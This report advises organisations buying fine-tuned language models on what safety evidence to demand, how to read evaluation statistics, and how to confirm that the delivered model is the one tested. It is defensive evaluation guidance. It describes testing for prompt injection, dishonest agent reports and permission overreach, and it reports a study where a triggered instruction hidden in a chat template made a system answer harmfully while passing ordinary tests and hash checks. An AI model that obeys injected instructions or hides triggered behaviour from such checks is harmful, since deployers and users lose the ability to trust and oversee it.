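The test protocol lets someone else repeat the work and interpret the scores. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. This made the comparison fair but, as they point out, doesn't show how each model behaves with its own prompt. A supplier that tested with such a prompt and shipped the product without it would probably overstate the product's safety. The protocol should also state how many questions and runs each score is based on, who or what graded the replies, and whether anyone compared an automatic judge's grades with human grades.

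Providing sample outputs takes the supplier almost no extra work, because it has already collected them. McCaslin and colleagues require at least one question and answer from each test, with a statement of whether the example is typical. A deployer should ask for more, perhaps 50 complete replies with their scores, and should pick the item numbers itself so that the supplier can't choose flattering ones. A reader would soon notice meaningless replies, such as the single letters that misled the judge model in the Canadian experiments.

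The supplier's list of known failures should include what triggers each one, how often it happens and what the supplier has done about it. A warning that "the model may make mistakes" doesn't help a deployer, because it is true of every model. An empty list should worry a deployer more than a long one, because serious testing nearly always finds some failures.

The file should also record who ran the tests and who paid for them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 0 to 2 for how fully each gave this kind of context. The average was 0.35 for evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how evaluators got the job, their conflicts of interest and their contracts. Only three reports dealt with integrity at all. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, so practice may have improved since. Testing by the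 supplier's own staff is acceptable for many purchases if the supplier discloses it. If the supplier hired outsiders, the deployer should ask whether it approached several and kept only the most favourable result.

Finally, the supplier should list what nobody tested, such as particular languages, long conversations or tool use. A deployer that knows about a gap can test it or avoid using the model for that kind of work. The supplier should also name the changes that would make the results out of date. None of the 20 reports did this, although Staufer and colleagues give substantial fine-tuning as an obvious example of such a change.

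### Behaviours the tests should cover

Depending on the use, the before-and-after results should include several of the following:

- **Harmful requests.** The tester makes them directly, then rephrases them, puts them into a fictional story, or builds up to them over several messages.
- **Excessive refusal.** The tester sends harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking how much paracetamol is toxic, and counts the refusals.
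- **Injected instructions.** The tester hides a command in a document, email or web page and checks whether the model obeys it.
- **Missing or conflicting information.** The tester removes a fact the model needs, or supplies two versions of it, and checks whether the model says so. Vought suggests comparing scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions.
- **Honest reporting in agent tasks.** The tester gives an agent a job it can't finish, perhaps because a file is missing, and compares its final report with the log of what it did.
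- **Staying within permissions.** The tester sets up a task that the agent could finish faster by using access nobody gave it.
- **Ordinary questions on other subjects.** These can reveal emergent misalignment.
- **Equal treatment.** The tester submits pairs of cases that differ only in a detail such as sex, age or religion.

The tests should be in the languages that the deployer's users write in. Public test sets exist for several of these behaviours. Han and Takahashi's suite covers harmful requests, excessive refusal and injected instructions, but it doesn't test whether an agent reports its own work honestly. A supplier may have to build that test, but it can be simple. A dozen impossible tasks with complete logs would reveal dishonest reporting if it were frequent.

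### Templates a deployer can borrow

A deployer can base its request on existing templates, though the older formats fit poorly. According to *EvalCards* (2025), the original model card predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations, while supplier factsheets describe a whole service, which may combine several models. Three newer templates together cover most of the evidence file.

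Chae and colleagues proposed the Safety Card for open-weight models in 2026. It focuses on where a model came from, how its makers aligned it and how it behaves under misuse. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting a test, and a reader can give each one a full point, half a point or none. Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues, are a checklist about the evaluators and the conditions they worked under.

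| Item in the evidence file | Safety Card | STREAM | Audit Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the tested checkpoint | Name and version | Exact version, with active safeguards | Version and components |
| Base model and training method | In detail | No | No |
| Summary of training data | Mostly about machine-written data and copyright | No | No |
| Results before and after fine-tuning | A box to tick | No | No |
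| Test protocol | Size of test, judge and date | In detail | In outline |
| Sample outputs | No | At least one per test | No |
| Known failures | Yes | No | Limits of the test only |
| Who tested and who paid | Who attacked the model, not who paid | Human graders only | In detail |
| What was not tested | Yes | No | Yes, with reasons to retest |

The Safety Card is the best starting point for a fine-tuned model, because it includes a notice that safety results apply only to one release and that anyone who modifies the model must evaluate it again. But many of its entries are checkboxes, which are weak evidence. A tick for resisting role-play attacks, for example, doesn't show how often the model resisted or how anyone tested it. Benchmark results are optional, because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important. Deployers need the benchmark results more, because origins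 and training data are poor predictors of drift. The card also has no entry for excessive refusal or for honest reporting by agents.

STREAM can fill the gap on measurement. Its first version covers only tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but McCaslin and colleagues expect much of it to suit other subjects, and its questions about grading and model versions aren't specific to chemistry. A high STREAM score means the report is clear, so a report on a dangerous model can score highly if it describes the danger fully. A supplier that has written its own private test can use the questionnaire in *Eval Factsheets* (2025) to describe how the test works.

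A practical request would combine the Safety Card's sections on origins, alignment and known limitations with STREAM's questions for each test that matters to the purchase. It needs only the Audit Cards questions about access, conflicts of interest and pay. Sending a small supplier all three in full would be counterproductive. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes up evaluators' limited time.

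### Three levels of request

The amount of evidence should depend on what could go wrong. The table below is also a proposal, and each level includes everything in the one before it. The numbers of sample replies are rough guides for seeing what the model does, and are too small to estimate how often it fails.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Internal drafts that a person checks and where mistakes are cheap | Answers to customers; agents with narrow permissions | Work that informs decisions about health, money, jobs or liberty; agents that change important systems |
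| Checkpoint, base model and method | Full details | No change | Advance notice of any new checkpoint |
| Training data | A short summary | Sources, languages and cleaning steps | A supervised look at some examples, if the data allows it |
| Results before and after | One test of harmful requests and one of excessive refusal | Every behaviour relevant to the use, reported separately and by language | Tests built from the deployer's own cases |
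| Protocol and outputs | Name of each test and judge; 10 sample replies | Everything needed to repeat the tests; 50 sample replies | All replies from the tests closest to the possible harm |
| Failures and gaps | A short list | How often each failure occurs | The remedy for each failure, and the changes that require a new test |
| Testers | Whether they work for the supplier | Conflicts of interest and pay | An outside evaluator, or the deployer, repeats the most important tests |

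Health care has guidance on where to draw such lines. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, recommends starting with how close a tool is to decisions about patient care and what could happen if it performs poorly. Hospitals are meant to use these factors to decide how often to check a tool already in use, but they work equally well before a purchase.

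The hospital should ask for the evidence that a high-risk use calls for. A quick reading of the guidance would rank the discharge assistant near the bottom for risk, because tools that only help with documentation need less frequent checks, but the patient's own doctor will prescribe from the summary. An invented dose of a blood thinner could kill someone, and the hospital doctor who signs the draft may not notice a number that looks plausible.

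| Item | What the hospital asks its vendor for |
|---|---|
| Identity | The name, date and hash of the checkpoint that will draft its summaries, with the system prompt and settings in daily use |
| Base model and method | The exact open-weight model and version; adapter or full training; number of passes; any safety repair |
| Training data | The number of records, the kinds of hospital and years they came from, who wrote the summaries, and how the vendor removed patients' details |
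| Before and after | Both models' results on the same harmful requests, harmless medical questions and faulty records |
| Protocol | The judge and standard behind the 98% refusal rate; the instructions given to the clinicians who rated 94% of drafts acceptable |
| Sample outputs | 50 drafts and 50 replies from the refusal test, which the hospital picks by number, and every draft from the faulty records |
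| Known failures | What was wrong with the 6% of drafts that the clinicians rejected, with medication errors listed separately |
| Testers | Whether the clinicians work for the vendor or have a financial interest in it |
| Not tested | Medical specialties, scanned letters, languages and very long records that the tests left out |

The request about rejected drafts may be the most valuable in the table, and it should be easy to meet. If most of the 6% were rejected for clumsy sentences, the rating is reassuring. If a third of them contained a wrong dose, then about one draft in 50 had a dangerous error, and the hospital should not buy the product in its present state.

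The faulty records are the only item that requires much new work, and the hospital is better placed than the vendor to prepare them. Its clinicians can take invented or anonymised records, delete a dose from some, put two conflicting medication lists in others, and insert a sentence that reads like an instruction into a few scanned letters. Because the vendor serves the model over the network, the hospital can submit the records itself and check each draft against the fault it planted in that record. The number of records it needs depends on how rare failures must be.

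This fits what hospitals are already encouraged to do. The two health organisations advise them to ask how a vendor tested its tool for the intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample typical of the hospital. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, likewise includes testing on local data and requesting vendors' model cards and bias data. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that the coalition also has its own form, the Applied Model Card, on which vendors can list known risks and biases.

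The hospital should be careful about the vendor's offer to tune the model. If the vendor trains the model on the hospital's sample, the new checkpoint will need testing again, and the sample will no longer be a fair test. The hospital should keep the faulty records to itself until the vendor has finished training.

### Requests that usually go too far

A demand for the full training data usually fails all three conditions. The discharge assistant learned from real patients' records, which the vendor may have no right to pass on. Another supplier's data may contain licensed material or be its main advantage over competitors. The deployer would also learn less than it hopes, because reading harmless-looking examples doesn't reveal which of them weaken safeguards. A summary, a few invented examples in the same format and tests of the finished model are more useful for the decision. But a deployer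 that supplied the data, or is paying for a model made only for it, can reasonably expect to keep a full copy.

Asking for the weights of a hosted model is also usually excessive. The weights are often the supplier's main asset, and a supplier that tuned a closed model doesn't have them. A deployer that wants an independent examination can instead ask the supplier to arrange access for an outside evaluator.

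The supplier should normally keep the full question set of a private safety test confidential too. Once the questions circulate, somebody may train a model on them, which would make later scores less meaningful. The supplier should also normally withhold working attacks that it hasn't yet fixed. The deployer can reasonably ask what kind of attack succeeded and how often, and ask to see a redacted example. If some details are too sensitive to share even in redacted form, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

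Suppliers can't meet some requests. A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model can't explain how the original developer chose its safety data, and it should be free to answer "we don't know". But it can test the model it sells, and it should provide those results. No supplier can honestly promise that a model will never produce a harmful answer. A deployer that insists on such a promise will favour the suppliers most willing to make it, who may not be the ones that tested most carefully.

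## How much do the reported numbers prove?

The hospital's vendor reported that its assistant refused 98% of harmful requests. If it refused 49 out of 50, its true refusal rate on requests of that kind could be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. If it refused 980 out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 97% to 99%. A percentage therefore means little without the number of prompts. A larger test reduces the effect of chance in choosing the prompts, but scores also change with the training run, the test settings and the judge.

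### Repeating the training or the test

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same fine-tuning while changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. They tuned two small open-weight models on two sets of harmless instructions, five times for each combination, and sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion weights complied with 73% of the requests after one run and 82% after another on the same data, a difference of about 40 requests.

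All of these combinations made the model clearly more harmful, so the direction of the change was reliable, though its size varied. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found closer agreement: repeat runs with a new seed matched the first ones within the margin of error. How much the seed matters appears to depend on the model and the test, and a supplier can't know how much it matters in its own case without repeating the training. Results from an earlier run show roughly what a recipe tends to do, but the delivered checkpoint may be several points safer or less safe, which only a test of that checkpoint can show.

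Testing one checkpoint twice can also give two different scores, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures, and a judge model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had replies in more than one category. Some of this variation came from the judge, which didn't always grade consistently.

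Overall scores are steadier than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. But a single reply is weak evidence that a model will reliably refuse a particular dangerous request. Fraser and colleagues also found that repeated scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original models, so a supplier that estimates the noise from the original model will probably underestimate it.

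Test settings can affect a score far more than chance does. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was 75% subtly harmful. The test questions asked whether the model would accept resources or powers that its task didn't require. With reasoning on, it gave the acceptable answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. A good score with reasoning on is therefore not evidence that the model will behave well in a product that runs with reasoning off.

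### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers usually have another language model grade the replies, and its mistakes can be large. For example, after multiple-choice training led models to answer in single letters, the judge used by Vishnubhotla and colleagues flagged 48.7% of one Qwen model's replies as harmful, up from 27.0%. The share rose from 6.8% to 35.8% for a larger Qwen model.

The team recommends measuring the coherence of replies alongside their safety. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) describes a practical way to do this, in which a reply counts as unsafe only if it is also coherent, and a second judge checks the main conclusions. A supplier should still report the number of incoherent replies separately, because a model that can no longer answer in sentences may be harmless but doesn't work as a product.

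An automated grader can also appear highly accurate while failing on fluent text. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares one such grader with human labels on 5,000 replies, 146 of them harmful. The grader agreed with the labels more than 93% of the time, but it missed 76 of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones. A grader that called every reply harmless would have agreed with the labels 97% of the time. Of the 76 missed replies, 63 presented the harmful content as education or explanation, which is also how a medical assistant normally writes.

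If people check a sample of the replies, the supplier can correct the score for such errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from two properties of the judge. Let *t* be the share of bad replies that it catches and *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. If the model's true failure rate is *R*, the judge will on average report

*R*ⱼ = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*R*, so *R* = (*R*ⱼ − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

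For the grader above, *t* is about 0.48 and *f* about 0.048. At these rates, a model that never failed would appear to fail 4.8% of the time, and a true worsening of 5 points would appear as only 2.2 points. Feng and colleagues also set a stricter pass mark to allow for uncertainty in *t* and *f*. That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 3%, 100 randomly chosen replies would contain only about three bad ones, too few to estimate what share the grader misses.

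Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison if it makes the same errors on both models. The formula mostly supports this, because subtracting one score from the other removes *f*, although missed failures still make the difference look smaller. But fine-tuning can change how a model writes, which can change the judge's error rates, as happened with the single letters. The human check must therefore include replies from the fine-tuned model.

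Using different judges for the two models would undermine the comparison. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score 141 replies from leading models to safety prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Kaplan attributes only 2% to 16% of the noise to the judge, but in those experiments one judge graded both models. A comparison by a single judge can therefore be fairly reliable, but scores from two suppliers that used different judges may not be comparable.

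How far to trust a judge also depends on the subject. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, consider most judges reliable for rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, where ratings differed from human ones by an average of 0.11 on a seven-point scale. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges unreliable on professional advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising overt harm such as violence. The hospital can reasonably accept an automated judge for malware requests, but its own clinicians should grade the drafts that contain medication errors.

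### Reading a difference between two models

Suppose a supplier sends the same 1,000 prompts to the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original fails on 20 and the tuned model on 35, so the failure rate rises by 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval shows how far chance could have moved that figure; in repeated tests, intervals calculated this way would include the true difference about 95% of the time. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *n* is the number of prompts, treating the two runs as independent gives an approximate interval of

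(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

| Test | Failures before | Failures after | Rise, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, runs treated as independent | 20 (2.0%) | 35 (3.5%) | 1.5 | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| 200 prompts, runs treated as independent | 4 (2.0%) | 7 (3.5%) | 1.5 | −1.7 to 4.7 |
| 1,000 prompts, compared prompt by prompt | 20 (2.0%) | 35 (3.5%) | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.4 |

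With 1,000 prompts, the tuned model is probably worse, but the true increase in its failure rate could be anywhere from negligible to almost three points. With 200 prompts and the same measured rates, the model might have improved, or its failure rate might have risen by nearly five points.

These intervals assume that the prompts are unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that when a test contains groups of related questions, the true margin of error can be over three times the usual estimate. If a supplier's 1,000 prompts are 200 requests, each worded five ways, the test may be little more informative than one with 200 prompts.

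The last row of the table uses the same totals but also considers which prompts each model failed. Say that both models failed on 17 prompts, the tuned model failed on another 18 that the original had passed, and the original failed on three that the tuned model passed. Only the 21 prompts with different results contribute to the difference. With *b* = 18 new failures and *c* = 3 repaired ones, the margin of error becomes

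1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*, or about 0.9 points.

The interval is narrower because comparing the results prompt by prompt removes the noise that comes from some prompts being difficult for both models. Miller recommends this method where practical, since it requires no extra testing when both models have already answered the same prompts. The supplier must share its result for each prompt. The deployer can then do the calculation in a spreadsheet or with a tool such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations.

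Results for individual prompts can also show changes that don't affect the total score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons involving compressed models, which are versions that take less computing power to run. In 145 of them the two accuracy scores were identical, but in 128 of those the two models had answered different questions correctly. Fine-tuning may produce more or less of this than compression does, but either way a deployer would want to know whether a dangerous failure had replaced a harmless one.

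### What zero failures proves

A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 300 trials can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. When a model passes every trial, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the failure rate that would still produce that result 5% of the time.

If a service receives 100,000 requests a month like those in the test, an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate would allow about 1,000 failures a month. To lower that limit to 10 failures a month, the supplier would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The calculation should count only requests like those in the test. If one in 1,000 of the service's 100,000 monthly requests is like them, a 1% failure rate would produce about one failure a month.

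Testing fifty requests six times each also gives 300 trials, but if the model responds to each request in much the same way every time, the limit is closer to 6% than to 1%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test prompts to predict the worst risk in a much larger set. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad reply, even if most replies are harmless, then base the forecast on the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is precise enough to warn a deployer about a hidden problem, but too rough to certify that a model is safe. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

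### Deciding how much worse is acceptable

Suppliers often report "no significant difference" after fine-tuning. This means only that chance could explain the difference, and a small test makes that result easy to get. Kaplan put 35 harmful requests to Qwen3.5-9B twice, before and after training on correct medical advice. The model's refusal rate fell from 87% to 79%, but chance could explain the drop. Across Kaplan's comparisons, the smallest change that a test of that size could reliably detect ranged from 11 to 23 points, so a supplier could truthfully report no significant difference even if its model's refusal rate had fallen by eight points.

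A better approach is for the deployer to set a margin, the largest worsening it will accept, before anyone sees the results. The supplier then has to show that any plausible worsening is smaller than the margin. The usual test is whether the upper end of a 90% confidence interval falls below the margin, which leaves a 5% risk of accepting a model that has worsened by the full margin.

In the prompt-by-prompt example above, that upper end is about 2.2 points. The model would fail with a margin of two points but pass with a margin of three, even though its worsening is statistically significant. In the 200-prompt test, the upper end is about 4.2 points, so the model would fail with either margin, even though its worsening isn't significant.

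*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how evaluation conditions affect safety scores, uses a margin of two points because its authors considered this the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. That margin is too wide for many purchases, since a model that originally failed 2% of the time could fail twice as often after fine-tuning and still be within it. Deployers should set the margin according to the harm that additional failures would cause. With 100,000 relevant requests a month, each point means 1,000 more failures a month. Deployers should also cap the final failure rate, because a model that was already unsafe could get only slightly worse and still pass.

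The margin determines how large the test must be. Singh gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing when the model's failure rate hasn't actually changed:

*n* = *q* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / *m*]²,

where *m* is the margin and *q* is the share of prompts on which the two models get different results. If they differ on 5% of prompts, a two-point margin needs about 770 prompts and a one-point margin about 3,100. The supplier will need more if the model has become slightly worse.

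Few published claims meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with item-by-item results for the tasks in question. Suppliers of fine-tuned models may not provide these either unless deployers ask for them.

### What the table may leave out

A supplier can make a tuned model look safer than it is without inventing any numbers. For example, it might train five checkpoints that each truly fail 3.5% of the time, and test each one on a separate sample of 200 prompts. The best of the five will have about four failures on average, or 2%. If the supplier publishes only that result, the tuned model will seem as safe as an original model that truly fails 2% of the time. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new prompts would remove this advantage.

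Choosing among tests can have the same effect. If a supplier runs 20 independent tests on a model whose behaviour hasn't changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level by luck. Kaplan describes how selection exaggerated one of the study's findings. A preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points on one kind of behaviour, but the drop was 12 points with newly written questions. The deployer should ask how many checkpoints, tests, judges and settings the supplier tried, and whether it chose the main comparison before seeing the results.

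A supplier can also train on the questions in a public test or keep adjusting the model until its score rises. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since a team that picks the checkpoint with the best score on a public benchmark is already tuning to it. A high public score may also reflect a narrow repair like the ten-example one that Guo and colleagues tested.

Questions the supplier hasn't seen are the best protection. If a model does much better on the public questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, the supplier has probably tuned it to the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an evaluation programme that keeps its test data hidden from models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will begin with models that process images as well as text, so most deployers will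 still need to write their own questions.

Averages can also hide a serious failure. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example cover ten subjects, with 100 prompts and two original failures in each. If all 15 additional failures concern medication, the failure rate for that subject rises from 2% to 17%, while the overall rate rises by only 1.5 points. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

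Separate results for each category help only if each category has enough prompts. A perfect score on 20 prompts can't rule out a failure rate of about 14%. If the budget covers only a few hundred more prompts, they should go to the categories where a failure would do the most harm.

### Questions to put to any results table

- Did the supplier test the delivered checkpoint with the settings it uses in daily service?
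- How many different prompts did it use, and how many times did the model answer each one?
- Did the same judge grade both models on the same prompts, and can the deployer see the result for each prompt?
- How many bad replies did the judge miss when people checked a sample from the fine-tuned model?
- What is the largest worsening that the results can't rule out, and is it below a margin that the deployer set in advance?
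- How many failures a month could occur at the expected number of requests?
- Which category got worse by the most, and how many prompts did it contain?
- How many other checkpoints, tests and settings did the supplier try, and where are those results?
- Could the supplier have seen these prompts before it finished training?

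## How can a deployer tell that the tested model is the one delivered?

A supplier's test results can be accurate but describe a different model from the one the deployer receives. The deployer therefore needs a chain of custody, which is a checkable link between the tested model and the one in use. This link is easy to establish when the supplier hands over the model's weights. When the supplier hosts the model, the deployer sees only its answers and, for now, mostly has to trust the supplier.

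### Matching the files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, a change to a single weight gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to make a second file that matches. A deployer can therefore compare two enormous files by comparing two lines of text. If the supplier hands over its weights, the check has five steps:

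1. Just before the test, the tester computes the hash of every file the model needs to run.
2. The tester loads the model from those files, runs the evaluation and writes the hashes in the report beside the results.
3. The supplier delivers the files and sends the report by a separate route, so that someone who tampers with the download can't also change the list of hashes.
4. The deployer computes the hashes again on its own machines and compares them with the list.
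5. The deployer repeats the comparison whenever it copies the model to another server.

The weakest step is showing that the test results came from the files named in the report. A matching hash shows only that the delivered files are those files. A supplier could test one checkpoint and accidentally record the hash of another. A deployer that holds the weights can catch this by rerunning some of the tests and checking that the scores agree within the margin of error. An outside evaluator can also remove most of the doubt by computing the hashes itself.

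The hashes can differ even if no one did anything wrong. If the supplier merges an adapter into the base model's weights, or saves the same weights in another format, the hash changes although the model behaves almost identically. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such transformation requires a new hash and signature. The supplier should therefore finish all conversions before the test and hash the files in the form it will ship.

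### Signatures and signed build records

A digital signature shows who wrote a list of hashes, which the list alone can't do because anyone can compute a hash. The supplier signs the list with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the supplier signed exactly that list.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program lists every file in a bundle with its hash. The bundle can include the weights, configuration, datasets and tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. One signature covers the whole list, so the check fails if any listed file changes. NVIDIA, the chip maker, signs each version of its own models this way.

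A signature is useful only if somebody checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models, notes that enforcing the check at download is still a manual job. Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations*, the documentation of an open-source signing project, also warns about missing records. A signature can show that nobody altered a file, but it can't reveal that a file is missing, so a supplier could hide an unfavourable test record by withholding it. A deployer's system should therefore reject a model when a required record is absent.

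A supplier can also use signed build records to link its claims about a model to the model's files. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that suppliers sign statements about how they made a model, including the versions of the data, the training scripts, the settings and the start and end times. A second set of statements covers the release and includes a summary of the tests. Each statement contains the hash of the model it describes. If the supplier attached last year's test summary to a new checkpoint, the hashes would not match, and an automatic check could block the model or hold it for human review.

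The proposal is a position paper without results. A signature on a test summary shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the claim is true. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out bad behaviour in the model itself. A matching hash is evidence that the delivered model is the one tested, but not that the test was good. If the hospital's vendor had tested its assistant only on malware requests, the hashes would still match and the signature would still be valid.

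### When the shipped file is a smaller copy

A supplier may test the full-size model but ship a quantized copy, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, perhaps 4 instead of 16. The two files will have different hashes. The deployer also can't assume that the two models behave alike, because Singh's comparisons showed that a compressed model can get the same total score as the original while answering different questions correctly.

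One remedy is to repeat the conversion and see whether it gives the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could do this for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF model collections on Hugging Face. GGUF is a popular file format for running models on one's own machines. Two of the collections contained no model file. For 148 of the other 198, the original weights and any calibration data were available in principle. But none of the 198 recorded the software environment that produced the quantized file, so none met the study's standard for an independent check.

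Model cards leave out only a little of the information needed to reproduce a quantized file. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight such files, made by one publisher from four models. Using only the details on the model cards, they reproduced one. When they added a compiler setting and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight were bit-for-bit identical on a common type of processor. In the one model they measured, changing the compiler setting altered a standard measure of prediction error by only 0.06%, a difference that chance could explain. But the setting also changes the file's bytes, and a verifier who gets a different file can't easily tell an honest conversion from a tampered one.

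Signing the quantized file doesn't prove that it was made faithfully from the tested model, because a dishonest converter can also sign an altered copy. This matters most when the converter is a third party. A deployer that buys directly from the supplier can more simply require the alignment tests to be run on the quantized file that the supplier will ship. The hash in the report is then the hash of the delivered file, so nobody has to reproduce the conversion to check it.

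### Everything besides the weights

The same weights can behave very differently with a different system prompt or filter. A component manifest lists every part of a product that affects its behaviour, with a hash or exact version for each.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hash check can miss changes to settings the manifest leaves out. The manifest in the study omitted the temperature setting and the chat template, the standard text that software wraps around each message before the model reads it. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs, and inserting an instruction into the template changed 77.5%, but the hash check passed both times. A harmless rewording of the system prompt made the check fail, although every decision the model made stayed the same. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the supplier what changed,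 not to reject the product automatically.

The table below adapts their list of components to a fine-tuned product.

| Component | What the supplier should record | Why the weights' hash isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and adapter | A hash for each file, or one for the merged file | An adapter on a different base version is a different model |
| Tokenizer and chat template | A hash for each | The template can carry instructions that the user never sees |
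| Numerical precision | The format, and the hash of the converted file | A host can convert the weights after the test |
| System prompt | A hash of the full text that the model receives | Fine-tuned models can depend on the prompt used in training |
| Filters and guard models | Versions and thresholds | A filter can block answers that the model would give, or stop blocking them |
| Tools and document collections | A hash of the tool definitions; a dated snapshot of the documents | An agent with a new tool can take new actions |
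| Temperature and reasoning settings | The values in daily use | A model can pass with reasoning on and fail with it off |
| Supporting software | Exact versions | Software that edits the answer can change it after the model has finished |

A supplier that wants to keep its system prompt confidential can still include the prompt's hash. If there is a dispute, the supplier can show the prompt to a neutral expert, who computes the hash and confirms that the test used that prompt.

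Governments have begun to standardise such lists. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for a "software bill of materials for AI", an inventory of the parts of an AI system. These include the model's hash, the models it descends from, its training methods and its security controls, such as input and output filters. The list is voluntary and has no separate entry for the system prompt or numerical precision, so a deployer should ask for both. For ordinary software, a 2026 update to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre includes component hashes and the author's signature among its new minimum elements.

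The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells anyone who writes an inventory without access to the model file to mark the file's hash as "unknown". A supplier that fine-tuned a closed model will have to do this, though it can still hash its own system prompt, tool definitions and filters.

### Why good answers don't identify the system

Su and colleagues tested how well a deployer could check the delivered product just by running the evaluation on it again. They built small AI systems from open-weight models and changed one component at a time: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieved documents, the supporting software, or the code that edits answers. Each version completed 120 artificial tasks, such as choosing a tool or refusing to reveal a secret. With three pairs of models and three random seeds, this produced 7,560 scored answers.

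Simple rules accepted 88.6% of the answers from the changed systems and 97.6% from the unchanged ones. A stronger judge model, GPT-5-nano, accepted 94.1% and 99.7% respectively, partly because it was better at recognising correct answers, and many answers from the changed systems were correct. But when the team asked the judge to look for signs that a system had departed from its declared policy, it flagged 54.0% of the answers from unchanged systems and 52.6% of those from systems with an altered prompt, so its flags did not help identify the altered systems.

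The hashes exposed every change in this part of the study, as expected, because the manifest covered every component the team altered. In another experiment, the team hid an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when a request contained a particular trigger. On the ordinary tests, the altered Qwen2.5-7B system made the same decisions as the original. On 58 requests containing the trigger, 81% of its answers were harmful. A hash of the system prompt revealed the change. When the team moved the instruction to the chat template, which the manifest didn't cover, both the tests and the hashes missed it.

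Su and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every test based on outputs. Let *ε* be the average difference between two systems' output probabilities on the kind of request in the test, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A test that sends *N* independent requests has some chance of flagging the original system by mistake. Its chance of flagging the changed system can exceed that by at most

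*N* × *ε*.

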